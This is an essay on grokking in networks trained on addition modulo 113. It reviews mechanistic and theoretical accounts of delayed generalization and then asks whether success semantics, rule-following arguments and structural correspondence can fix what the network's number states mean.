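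One result is harder to fit with this theory, under which the critical size depends on which mechanism is more efficient and not on how strong the weight decay is. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 53 with about 840 training pairs. The networks did not generalize at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. In this theory, weight decay can still affect how fast the change happens, so the networks with weaker weight decay may just have needed more training.

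Weight decay seems to help build the circuit as well as remove the memorized answers. When Nanda and colleagues turned it off, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. They suspect that weight decay and dropout both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier circuit does, while the other penalty encourages it to use few. If so, training has to favour this particular solution, not just small weights in general.

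### Rival explanations of the delay

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the delay to a change in how the network learns. Early in training, the weights move so little that the network in effect keeps the random features it started with and learns only how to combine them. Researchers call this the kernel regime. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network in this regime can fit the training pairs but cannot generalize unless it is trained on at least a fixed share of the whole table, whatever the table's size. The proof relies on symmetry, since the inputs are bare symbols and the network would learn just as well at this stage if someone shuffled them. Later, weak regularization moves the weights further, and the network forms new features.

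Their experiments with two-layer networks agree with this. The features hardly changed until the network had fitted its training data, and then they changed drastically. Starting with smaller weights shortened the delay and could remove it.

The account explains why memorizing comes first, which Varma and colleagues assume, so the two explanations compete less than they seem to. This account is harder to reconcile with Swaroop's finding that neurons already have useful frequencies and phases when memorization ends. But the networks differ in design and starting weights, and starting weights matter a good deal here, so both results may be correct for the networks they came from.

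Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) studied the slow change after memorization mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They proved that training under very weak weight decay has two stages. The weights first move quickly to values that fit the training data, then slowly shrink while fitting the data equally well. The slow stage becomes noticeable after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay doubles that time.

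Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, reaches a similar result and gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training problem is 1 + 1 = 2. Its weights start at −1 and 1 and soon reach 0 and 2, which gives the right answer. But the model cannot add, since for 3 + 4 it gives 0 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 8. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the training problem equally well. Of these pairs, 1 and 1 has the smallest sum of squares (2, compared with 4 for 0 and 2), and weight decay slowly moves the model there. The model can then add any two numbers, and its answer to the training problem has stayed at almost exactly 2 throughout the drift.

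Smaller weights do not always give better answers to new problems, and Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem alone does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also does not cover networks like the one Nanda and colleagues trained, whose loss can always fall further as the weights grow. Musat's proof also uses a different loss from that network's, but in experiments with Musat's loss on modular addition, the direction of change matched the prediction most closely during grokking.

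In the network of He and colleagues, the total size of the weights kept growing while held-out loss dropped sharply. It began to fall only at around step 10,000, when held-out accuracy was already close to 100%. Before then, weight decay was trimming the stray frequencies in each neuron while the main frequency grew. A fall in the total size of the weights is therefore not a reliable sign that the Fourier circuit is taking over.

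Some theories focus on timing. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) is meant to complement the efficiency account, which explains what mechanism the network ends up using but not how long the change takes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) examines whether the measured speeds of memorizing and generalizing predict the size at which networks begin to grok. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes a proposal that draws on the physics of glass. On this view, general solutions are plentiful, but the network reaches them late because its weights barely move once the loss is small.

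Nanda and colleagues measured steady progress in the restricted and excluded losses, which counts against the older idea that training moves the network at random until it reaches a general solution. Many of their one-layer networks also grokked without slingshots, which are sudden bursts of instability in training. This counts against another older idea, that grokking depends on them.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, reject explanations based on weight decay and small weights. Their networks grokked without weight decay, and while their weights grew. But these networks learned partly by copying the output probabilities of a teacher, a network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with another modulus. With neither the teacher nor weight decay, the same kind of network did not grok in 15,000 steps. The experiment shows that something other than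 weight decay can lead a network to the general solution, but weight decay may still matter when a network has only the correct answers to learn from.

*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reviews some of the other evidence against relying on the size of the weights alone. Boursier and colleagues report that when a network chooses among fixed answers, grokking without weight decay tends to come much later and less sharply.

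### Where the waves come from

Most of these accounts don't explain why the general solution should consist of waves. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived this from the training data. For a fixed first number *a*, the table matches each *b* with the answer that lies *a* places further round the ring. Shifting a wave round the ring changes its phase but not its frequency. As a result, when the weights are small, each frequency in each neuron grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

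Their equations become simple if a frequency has the same strength x in all three of a neuron's sets of weights (one for each input and one for the output) and the phases line up:

dx/dt ≈ Cx² − λx

Here C depends on the data, and λ is again the strength of weight decay. The frequency grows if x is greater than λ/C and dies away if x is smaller. Growth also speeds up as x increases, so a frequency with a small initial lead soon dominates its neuron. He et al. found the same kind of competition and compared it to a lottery, with the random starting weights as tickets.

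Weight decay thus sets a threshold that neurons must pass to survive. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank to almost nothing, and each of the few that grew had concentrated on a single frequency. Without weight decay, the network fitted all its training data but got none of the held-out pairs right, although it had trained on 80% of the table (with a tenth of the answers replaced by random ones).

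If this is right, the waves begin to grow in the first steps of training, alongside the memorized answers, so it is misleading to say that a network first memorizes and then learns to add. However, the derivation assumes small weights and, in its simplest form, training on the whole table. A transformer that has just memorized 3,830 answers from 30% of the table meets neither condition, so the restricted and excluded losses remain the more direct evidence for the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation.

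## How checked success could fix what an answer means

Success semantics grew from an example in Ramsey's half of *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), a debate about what it is to judge that something is so. A chicken stops eating a kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it, and we might say that the chicken believes such caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggested that this belief could consist simply in the chicken's behaviour, which is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. More generally, actions that are useful if and only if p is the case amount to a belief that p, and the belief is true when the actions are useful.

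The definition allows for error, because a chicken that avoids harmless caterpillars misses a meal and has a false belief. It does not refer to the chicken's brain. Ramsey did not offer the definition as a theory of all belief. He turned next to the beliefs that people express in words, which he explained partly by how names combine in the mind.

In 1990, J. T. Whyte extended the idea to every belief. His principle, which Nanay quotes, is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it causes will fulfil the desire behind that action, whichever desire it is. The person who goes to the cupboard for biscuits might want to eat them or hide them from the children, but either plan succeeds only if the biscuits are there.

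Nanay thinks this goes too far, and he limits the theory to states that guide an action directly. One of his examples is a science museum demonstration. Visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and they miss a basketball hoop until they have practiced. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. According to Nanay, their belief about the hoop's position stays the same during this relearning, so some simpler state must be guiding the throw. That state is correct when the hoop is where the throw needs it to be. Being correct makes the throw more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the thrower's mind, but doesn't guarantee it.

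The network is closer to the chicken and the thrower than to the person who wants biscuits, because it has no words and only one task, and the state in question leads directly to its answer.

### The act, the aim and the success

To apply the theory to the network, we need counterparts to a person's beliefs, desires and actions.

| Part in the theory | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| State | Belief about the biscuits | Activations that give 37 the highest score |
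| Aim | Eating a biscuit | Agreement with the checker |
| Act | Going to the cupboard | Giving the answer 37 |
| Success | Finding biscuits | The checker's answer is also 37 |
| Condition of success | The biscuits are in the cupboard | The two inputs add up to 37 |

The aim is the hardest part to fill. Whyte's principle explains the truth of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, but Papineau (1993) points out in *Philosophical Naturalism* that what fulfils a desire also needs explaining. Adding that a desire's object is whatever results from acting on it with true beliefs doesn't help. Papineau compares this to solving one equation with two unknowns. His own solution is that a desire is for the result it has the biological purpose of producing.

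Another proposal is that a desire is for whatever makes it go away. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* mentions the obvious problem that a glass of sour milk can end a desire for food. But sour milk doesn't encourage anyone to drink it again the next time they are hungry, so one can add that what the desire is for must also reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

The checker does something like this for the network. It changes the weights so that the accepted answer becomes more probable the next time the same pair comes up. This is the only aim in the system, so we don't have to work out the aim as well as what the answer means. Shea's task functions are another way of supplying an aim. People wrote the list of accepted answers, but the comparison is a physical process that runs the same way whatever anyone takes the symbols to mean. In that respect it is more like the poison in the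 caterpillar than the shapes on a calculator's display.

Weight decay is not part of the checker, because it acts in the same way whether the answers are right or wrong.

### Whether loss is a kind of success

Nanda and colleagues trained their network on supplied answers, but some other systems learn from a pass-or-fail reward. These systems are more like the chicken, which finds out that eating a caterpillar was a mistake but not what to eat instead.

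Pass-or-fail feedback carries less information than the loss. A network guessing at random would answer 37 about once in 113 attempts, and each fail would rule out only the answer it had just tried. The loss raises the score for 37 and lowers the other 112 from the first step. This difference affects how fast the network learns, but each pair has the same single accepted answer under both kinds of feedback.

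A network trained on supplied answers can count as successful, rather than as merely copying, because the accepted answer is not part of its input. The network has to produce 37 from the symbols for 100 and 50, and its output is compared with the accepted answer afterwards.

A more awkward difference is that the loss has no pass mark, since it depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Suppose this probability is 40%, which makes the loss about 0.92. The network's top answer is right if no other answer gets more than 35% and wrong if another answer gets 45%, but the loss is the same in both cases. Training therefore takes no account of which answer the network gives, although the table lists giving a particular answer as the act. Treating the whole set of 113 probabilities as the act doesn't help, because the network can always reduce its loss a little further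 and so never fully succeeds.

This difference disappears once the loss is low enough. If the loss on a pair is below about 0.69, the correct answer has more than half the probability, so it must be the top answer and the network passes on that pair. A network that already gets its training pairs right and keeps lowering its loss on them soon reaches this level on all of them. From then on, a pass-or-fail test would also accept every answer with a low loss. The theory can therefore treat the loss as a checker, although early in training it is a poor guide to which answers succeed.

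### The problem of necessary truths

The chicken's success depends on a real condition, because caterpillars of a given kind might or might not be poisonous. The right answer to a sum doesn't depend on any such condition. In arithmetic modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37 whatever the rest of the world is like, so the answer 37 is right under all conditions and the answer 38 is right under none.

If content is the condition for success, the state that answers 37 to 100 + 50 has the same content as the state that answers 7 to 3 + 4, because the condition for each always holds. All wrong answers likewise share a condition that never holds. The theory was supposed to explain how a state could mean 37 in particular, but it can only distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

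Ramsey accepted something close to this. He held that the propositions of pure mathematics are tautologies, like "p or not-p", which exclude no possibility and so express no belief. Adding a tautology to a sentence doesn't change what the sentence means, so on Ramsey's view "the caterpillars are poisonous, and 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113" means only that the caterpillars are poisonous.

The same reasoning implies that the chicken believes that 100 + 50 is 37. Its behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous. It is therefore also useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous and 100 + 50 is 37, since the second part never makes a difference. Pettit (1998) makes the general point that a behavioural account of belief, taken strictly, implies that everyone believes all necessary truths. On such an account, an untrained network with even one state that had any content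 would count as representing the entire addition table.

Later versions of the theory have the same problem. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* states Whyte's principle in a form that defines a truth condition as a possible state of affairs. No possible state of affairs makes 100 + 50 equal 38, so the wrong answer has no truth condition, and it is hard to see how it could even be false. Nanay's version compares the chance of success when a state is correct with the chance when it is incorrect. For a sum, one of these cases is impossible and so has a probability of zero, and on the usual definition, a probability conditional on such a case is undefined.

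Papineau noticed the difficulty and asked in what sense, if any, the truth of a mathematical judgement could matter to the success of an action. Later in the book, he argued that we should take mathematical judgements at face value, as claims about abstract objects such as numbers, but treat them as useful fictions and not believe them. He offered no general theory of how they come to be about anything. His view is about whether to accept mathematical claims and assumes that they already have a meaning, so it can't explain how a state in a network comes to have one.

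### A repair: content from the whole pattern

The trouble comes from looking at one problem at a time. The state that gives 37 the highest score could occur with any of the 12,769 pairs. It would succeed with the 113 pairs that add up to 37 modulo 113, such as 0 + 37 and 100 + 50, and fail with the other 12,656. Which pair the network has received is not a necessary truth, so the condition that its two numbers add up to 37 sometimes holds and sometimes doesn't.

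On the repaired theory, this condition is the content of the state. The state that produces 38 succeeds with a separate set of 113 pairs, so its content is different. To find the content of any one answer, we have to look at the whole pattern of inputs and accepted outputs.

Papineau takes a similar approach, but he does so to answer the objection that a false belief can lead to success by luck. He replies that the theory concerns types of belief, not single occurrences, and that a truth condition has to guarantee success for every occurrence of the type. The network's training also acts on the pattern of answers, because no answer gets feedback entirely separate from the feedback on others.

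The repair handles errors well. If the network answers 37 to 100 + 51, its state has the false content that they add up to 37. If it answers 12, its state has a different false content, that they add up to 12. Without the repair, both answers would have the same impossible condition.

The repair does depend on the device receiving varied problems, though. If a device only ever receives 100 and 50 and always lights up 37, its success condition holds for every problem it can receive, so the repair gives it no content about sums. This seems right, because the device would do just as well if its light meant "the power is on".

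A critic could still say that the repair finds contingency in the wrong place. Once the network has received 100 and 50, the only thing left for it to get right is the sum, which could not have been otherwise. One reply is that the content concerns symbols, because the researchers could have numbered them differently and put another symbol in the place of 37. But then the network's states are about labels. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* sets out Paul Benacerraf's demand that mathematical language get the same kind of semantics as the rest of language. A theory on which the chicken's state concerns poison but the network's concerns only a label would not obviously meet that demand.

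It is probably better to concede the point and accept a more modest theory. The repair explains how a state can classify the pair it comes with by its sum, which is all the network's task requires. It doesn't explain what it would be to believe, as a truth of arithmetic, that 100 + 50 is 37.

Simon Blackburn's version of success semantics may offer a second solution. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) quotes it in a form that applies to the parts of a representation. A part refers to a thing if actions based on that part, when they succeed, typically do so at least partly because of something about the thing. "Because" makes finer distinctions than "under the condition that". The answer 37 succeeds because of a fact about 100 and 50, not a fact about 3 and 4, although both facts are necessarily true. Arithmetic is part of the explanation because the checker's list was made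 by adding the numbers, which is why it has 37 in that place.

Neither version completely fixes what the symbols mean. Papineau observes that the link between true belief and fulfilled desire survives if we swap what the terms refer to, as long as we make the same swap in beliefs and desires. Suppose that each symbol in the addition table stands for double its usual number, modulo 113. The symbols in the line "100 + 50 = 37" then stand for 87, 100 and 74, and the line is still true because 87 + 100 is 187, which is 74 modulo 113. Every other line also stays true, because doubling both inputs doubles their sum. The same answers are accepted and the same acts succeed under both readings.

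The pattern fixes how the answers relate to one another and to the inputs, but it does not fix which number each symbol stands for. To choose between the readings, a success theorist has to appeal to something outside the pattern, such as how the researchers made the list or a further use for the answers. If the network's output made a machine count out 37 screws, for example, the usual reading would have an obvious advantage.

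### Other beliefs and unforeseen obstacles

Critics of success semantics often point out that actions depend on more than one belief. A true belief about the biscuits is no use to someone with a false belief about where the kitchen is. Papineau replies that each belief contributes to many actions, alongside different beliefs, so we can work out all the truth conditions together, like the unknowns in simultaneous equations.

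The objection barely applies to the state that gives 37 the highest score, because that state leads to the answer without help from any other. It does apply if we want to assign content to each circle in the Fourier circuit. The circle at frequency 14 gives 37 and 45 almost equal scores, so it rarely determines the answer by itself. Its content would have to come from what it adds to the other circles over many problems, as in Papineau's equations.

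In 1994 Robert Brandom raised a different objection, that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true, because of an obstacle the agent has never thought about, such as the locked cupboard in Nanay's example. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Brandom and Nanay reply that if this extra belief covers whatever else success requires, Whyte's principle is true by definition and explains nothing.

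González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of emptiness is too hasty, but that obstacles remain a serious problem. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling could act on this by cooking pasta or by calibrating a thermometer. Rotten pasta would spoil only the cooking, and salt in the water would spoil only the calibration, so comparing the two plans shows that neither fresh pasta nor unsalted water is part of the belief. But if somebody knocks the pot over, both plans fail, so the comparison can't rule out the pot staying upright as part of the belief. The problem is worst for agents that can act in only a few ways, such as young children and animals.

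By that standard, the network does about as badly as an agent can, because all it can do with the state for 37 is answer 37. Suppose the checker's list wrongly gives 38 for 100 + 50. The correct answer, 37, then fails, so success requires both that the numbers add up to 37 and that the list has no error there. Why shouldn't the second condition be part of the content too?

One reply, which González de Prado Salas traces to Brandom, is to compare the state with other states instead of comparing its different uses. All 113 answers need an accurate list, so this requirement can't distinguish the state for 37 from the state for 38, and we can leave it out of both. González de Prado Salas points out that this method has a gap, because some obstacles may affect only one state. For example, a faulty checker might reject the answer 37 every time and treat the others normally.

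Nanay's appeal to chance avoids the demand for a guarantee, but it lets in too many conditions. In González de Prado Salas's example, a frog in the northern hemisphere shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is in that hemisphere too, but that is surely not what the frog represents. Similarly, the answer 37 is more likely to succeed if the sum is between 30 and 40. If all pairs are equally likely, its chance is then 1 in 11, compared with zero if the sum is outside that range. Choosing the condition that makes success most likely would not single one out if the checker is accurate, because success is certain if the sum is 37 and also under the narrower condition that the numbers are 100 and 50.

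Ramsey's original wording breaks the tie, because he required a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. "The numbers are 100 and 50" is sufficient but not necessary, since 37 is also right for 99 + 51. "The sum is between 30 and 40" is necessary but not sufficient. With an accurate list, only the condition that picks out exactly the 113 right pairs is both. But an accurate list is one that agrees with addition, and we can't assume that addition is the standard when the theory has to establish that. So the success theorist needs some history, such as the fact that the researchers produced the list by adding. This brings the theory closer to Papineau's, in which purposes come from the past.

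### What the memorizing network has

On average, about 34 of the training pairs have the answer 37, and the memorizing network gives that answer to all of them and to no other training pair. If content depends on success with the training pairs, this network already has all the success the theory requires, and the Fourier circuit can't add any.

The memorizing network may have 34 different patterns of activation with nothing in common except that each gives 37 the highest score. Ramsey identified the chicken's belief by what the chicken does, and Nanay identifies a state by its place just before an action. On either approach, 34 patterns that lead to the same act can count as one type of state, which offers a reply to a critic who says the network has no single state for 37. Ramsey took a similar attitude to the make-up of names in his account of beliefs expressed in words, where he remarked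 that nobody learns anything about chess by discussing the atoms in the chessmen.

Ignoring the mechanism makes it easy to credit the memorizing network with content, but harder to say exactly what that content is. The 34 pairs all have the sum 37, but they also all belong to a particular list of 34 pairs, and the checker never tests the network on a pair that meets one of these conditions but not the other.

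## What success on part of the addition table leaves undecided

The checker compares the network's answers with the correct ones for about 3,830 training pairs and never checks the other 8,939. Addition modulo 113 fits every answer the checker accepts, but so does any other table with the same entries for the training pairs. Each of the 8,939 remaining entries could be any of 113 numbers, so 113⁸⁹³⁹ tables, or about 10¹⁸³⁵², share those training entries. Each table describes an operation because it gives one answer for every pair, but only one of these operations is addition modulo 113.

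More than a million rivals (8,939 × 112) differ from addition in a single entry, for example by giving 5 for 60 + 30. Ruling out operations for which the order of the numbers matters still leaves about 10⁶⁵⁰⁰ of them, because in about 3,180 cases neither a pair nor its mirror image is a training pair.

Networks can also learn tables that have nothing to do with addition. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) trained networks on random answers to all 12,769 pairs, with each pair given the same answer in either order. Larger networks memorized more of these answers. So a network's success in memorizing 3,830 sums need not depend on their being sums.

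### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke posed a puzzle of this kind in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes it. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, the answer should have been 5. The person's past answers fit both operations equally well. The sceptic grants every fact about the person's mind and behaviour, and asks which of them makes it true that the person meant addition, not how anyone could know it.

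The network's version of quus gives the sum for training pairs and 5 for all others. The puzzle applies to states inside a network as well as to words. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) argues that whatever gives an expression its meaning must let us read off how to use it correctly, and that the same holds for thoughts. If the state that produces 37 means anything, some fact must settle whether that state would be correct for 60 + 30.

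Ordinary addition never ends, so Kripke's sceptic can always find numbers that nobody has added. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, conclude that a held-out test can't show that a model has learned a rule, because it only adds more cases to a finite sample. The models they tested added almost perfectly up to the length of number used in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. The grokked network's modular table is finite, so researchers can check all of it. If the network gets all 12,769 pairs right, no rival operation fits its answers. The sceptic's problem remains for a theory that counts only successes on training pairs, and for a network that succeeds only on those pairs.

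### What the network would answer

A success theorist could appeal to the network's dispositions, meaning the answers it would give to pairs it hasn't yet received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two difficulties with this idea for people. Nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, and people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions determined meaning, this person would mean some other operation by "plus", and 28 would be correct.

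Mistakes are a much bigger problem than input length, since the network can receive only 12,769 pairs and has an answer to each. The memorizing network's answers together define a single operation, but that operation differs from addition in almost all of the 8,939 held-out entries. If dispositions fix content, the network represents this strange operation, and none of its answers are mistakes.

Perhaps we should ask what the network would answer in better conditions. Blackburn defended dispositions in roughly this way, arguing that a glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, even though it would decay before it got there. Boghossian later objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any change in its nature, whereas a person would need an impossibly large brain to add the largest numbers.

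For the network, better conditions would presumably mean more training, after which it would add. But more training changes the weights, so we would no longer be asking about the same network. An untrained network with random weights would also add after enough training, and it would be odd to conclude that it already represents sums. Whether more training leads to addition also depends on the settings, since the networks of Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without regularization. If what a network's states mean depended on what it would do after more training, turning off weight decay at epoch 1,400 would immediately change what they mean, even though every weight and activation would still be the same.

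A more modest disposition is the network's tendency to change its answers when corrected. If researchers added 60 + 30 to the training pairs, the network would soon answer 90. But it would also learn to answer 5 if the checker's list had 5 there, so this disposition depends on whatever standard the checker uses.

### The checker's standard and the designers' purpose

If the checker is a stored list of 3,830 answers, it has no entry for 60 + 30 and fits all the rival operations as well as it fits addition. If it is a program that adds each pair it receives, it would give 90 for 60 + 30, although training never uses it on that pair. If researchers ran the same training with each checker, the feedback at every step and the final weights would be identical. Yet the state for 37 would mean a sum in one network and not in the other, and this difference in content couldn't explain anything either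 network does.

Some success theorists might accept this, because they already hold that physically identical creatures with different histories can differ in content. But this case is extreme, because the two networks received even the same feedback.

Kripke's solution appeals to a community whose members judge one another's answers. Barman and colleagues point out that a speaker is constantly open to such correction, whereas a model under test is only compared with a fixed record of past judgements. They add that a shared practice can determine which answer is correct without showing what ability produces it. The people who train the network would accept only 90 for 60 + 30, so they are entitled to mark 37 wrong, but it doesn't follow that a state inside the network means that the sum is 37.

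Appealing to the designers' purpose has the same limitation. Kripke considered the idea that a machine could embody addition, and replied that machines break down. Which of a machine's outputs count as malfunctions depends on what its designer intended. If the researchers intended the memorizing network to add, about 70% of its possible outputs are malfunctions. But they had the same intention before training began, when the weights were random. So a purpose can determine what answers the network should give without determining what its states mean. Similarly, a teacher may want a pupil to add when the pupil has only memorized the answers.

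### A content limited to the training pairs

The success theorist could instead drop the reference to sums and say that the state for 37 means only that the pair is on a particular list of about 34 training pairs. This interpretation fits all the feedback, and the memorizing network's state would have this content as soon as the network got those pairs right.

The conditions "the sum is 37" and "the pair is on the list" differ for the network, because about 79 pairs that add up to 37 aren't on the list. This makes it harder to avoid choosing between them than in an example where Nanay accepts a similar lack of detail. In his example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. The state that guides her hand represents where the man's face is, not who he is, so it is the same state whichever name she has in mind. Since Leach and Grant are one man, a slap that reaches one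 also reaches the other.

After grokking, the checker still tests the same training pairs, so the condition for success hasn't changed, and the state should still mean that the pair is on the list. But the network now answers 37 to all 113 pairs that add up to 37. On this limited reading, its answers to the 79 held-out pairs are false, even though they show that it has learned to add.

### Whether the wrong answers are false

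The memorizing network answers 37 for the 34 training pairs and for an average of about 79 held-out pairs, very few of which add up to 37. The state could simply mean "one of these 113 pairs".

This is a form of the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised against theories that base content on causes. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes it as the problem of how a representation can have a definite content when cases of error also cause it. If both cats and crumpled paper in the street cause a certain state, the state might mean *cat or crumpled paper*, in which case someone who took the paper for a cat would not be mistaken.

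The table compares three possible contents for the state in a hypothetical case where the memorizing network answers 37 to all three pairs. Of these, only 100 + 50 is a training pair.

| Content of the state for 37 | 100 + 50 | 60 + 30 | 20 + 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers add up to 37 | True | False | True |
| The pair is on the list of 34 training pairs | True | False | False |
| The pair is one of those to which the network answers 37 | True | True | True |

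A success theorist can partly defend against the content in the bottom row, because the theory bases content on when an answer succeeds, not on what causes it. The checker has never accepted 37 for 60 + 30, so no success justifies including that pair, but the checker has never rejected that answer either. To exclude the pair, the theorist has to add either that a content covers only pairs with a record of success, which leads to the list, or that some standard also applies to unchecked pairs, which leads back to the difficulties above.

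The network's answer to 60 + 30 is false whether its state is about a sum or about a list of pairs, but for different reasons. If the state is about a sum, the network has got the sum wrong, and the state for 90 would have been true. If the state is about a list, none of the network's 113 possible answers would have been true, because 60 + 30 is on none of the lists. In that case the network has in effect mistaken an unfamiliar pair for a familiar one, rather than made a mistake about addition.

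Lucky correct answers, such as one to 20 + 17, could in principle distinguish the two contents, because they are true as sums but false as claims about the list. But Swaroop's memorizing networks produced hardly any of them.

### What the mistakes look like

Kripke proposed another test of whether someone means addition. Even their wrong answers should "seem to agree with ours in procedure". Someone who answers 28 to 19 + 19 passes this test, because forgetting to carry explains that particular answer.

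A noisy Fourier circuit would pass too. In the example with five circles, where the correct answer was 37, the highest-scoring wrong answers were 21 and 53, so noise should produce many answers that are 16 too low or too high, whatever the sum.

The memorizing network's mistakes seem to depend instead on which pairs it was trained on. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) describes held-out accuracy at this stage as near chance, as expected from a network with no information about the sum. A network with approximate information about the sum should do better. Swaroop's networks did far worse than chance, probably because they had learned which answers went with each number in the training pairs.

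Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, tested whether a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. They used the same design as Nanda and colleagues, with p = 113 and 30% of the table for training. Even on the training data, the two answers didn't reliably agree until the network grokked. Before then, a network might output 37 for 100 + 50 and 12 for 50 + 100. If its states were about sums, it would be giving two different sums for the same two numbers, but there is no conflict if they are about a list, which can include one order without the other. The network of He and colleagues treated the two orders alike, but only because of its symmetrical design.

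Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, also measured how much a network's predictions differed on problems that should have the same answer because sums can be regrouped. For example, 37 + 10 and 100 + 60 have the same answer modulo 113 because both equal 100 + 50 + 10. The differences shrank only after memorization. Across 20 runs for each task, a threshold separated the runs that went on to perfect held-out accuracy from those that didn't, although it was not perfectly sharp.

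The list therefore explains more of the observed mistakes than the sum does. The main evidence on the other side is Swaroop's finding that a memorizing network's weights already contain much of the information needed for the Fourier circuit. One could argue from this that the network represents sums but noise spoils its answers, although ordinary noise wouldn't push accuracy so far below chance. A more direct test would be to sort the wrong answers by their distance from the correct one and see whether particular distances, like 16 in the example above, are unusually common.

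### What would give the memorizing network sums

Blackburn's version of the theory allows us to explain the memorizing network's successes by the fact that the researchers made the list of answers by adding. This explanation could give the network's state for 37 arithmetical content as soon as the network has memorized the answers, whatever its internal structure. But the content would then depend on a past event that affected the network only by supplying 3,830 answers. Any other source of the same answers would have produced the same network.

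Another way is to restrict which operations a state can be about. Suppose the theory allows only operations that form a group, which means that regrouping never changes the result, one element leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an opposite that undoes it. Because 113 is prime, every group operation on 113 symbols is addition modulo 113 with the symbols renamed. If f(a) is the new name of a, then every training pair has to satisfy

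f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

with all sums taken modulo 113. This gives about 3,830 equations for only 113 unknowns. If the training pairs are a random selection, the only solutions are almost certainly those that multiply every number by the same constant, and all of these renamings produce the ordinary addition table. The restriction thus reduces the number of possible operations from about 10¹⁸³⁵² to one.

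This brings in structure, but only as a limit on what a state can mean. A structural theory also requires the relations among the network's states to mirror those among numbers. The success theorist could leave out that requirement, but would then need a reason to apply the laws of groups to a network that may answer 100 + 50 and 50 + 100 differently. Group operations are simpler, but that isn't reason enough. Kripke objected to a similar appeal to simplicity. He argued that we can use simplicity to choose between two hypotheses about what someone means, but not to determine what fact the hypotheses are about.

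A better reason would be that the network itself is biased towards operations that obey these laws. There is little sign of this bias early in training. The limit that Mohamadi and colleagues proved on early generalization is also some evidence against an early bias, although it concerns the network's average error and may not hold for its accuracy. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a network that has learned the rule must represent the cyclic structure of the numbers and reuse it for every input. Freeborn likewise uses mappings between the network's internal activity and arithmetic to explain why it counts as adding rather than performing some other operation. These are facts about how the network's states are organized, so a success theorist who uses them to rule out the rival operations is relying on structure.

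## How shared structure could fix what a number state means

Shea gives an exact definition of the match on which structural theories rely, which he calls a structural correspondence. Take some vehicles with a relation V between them, and some things in the world with a relation H between those. They correspond if a rule f pairs every vehicle with one of the things, leaves none of the things out, and meets this condition for any two vehicles v₁ and v₂:

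V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

On a map, f pairs dots with towns. V might be the relation "within 5 cm of" and H the relation "within 5 km of", so two dots are within 5 cm of each other exactly when their towns are within 5 km of each other.

Addition relates three numbers at a time, and the definition extends to relations of any size. Let H(a, b, c) mean that a plus b gives c modulo 113. H holds for 12,769 of the 1,442,897 possible triples, including 100, 50 and 37. The network's states correspond to this structure if some relation V among them satisfies

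V(x, y, z) if and only if f(x) + f(y) = f(z) modulo 113

The rule can pair more than one state with the same number. This is useful because the network has one state for 37 as an input and a later one for 37 as a sum.

### Why resemblance alone is too easy

The simplest structural theory holds that a state gets its content from resemblance itself. Shea names Robert Cummins, Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie as defenders of such views. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that O'Brien and Opie also give a role to how a system interprets the resemblance. Without an addition like this, the theory can't distinguish the memorizing network from the one that adds.

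A network that adds modulo 3 is enough to show the problem. Suppose it has memorized its answers, and a single neuron has arbitrary activations of 0.7 for the number 0, 0.1 for 1 and 0.4 for 2. Now define a relation V by a table, so that V holds of three activations if the third is the entry in the row of the first and the column of the second.

| V | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
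| **0.1** | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

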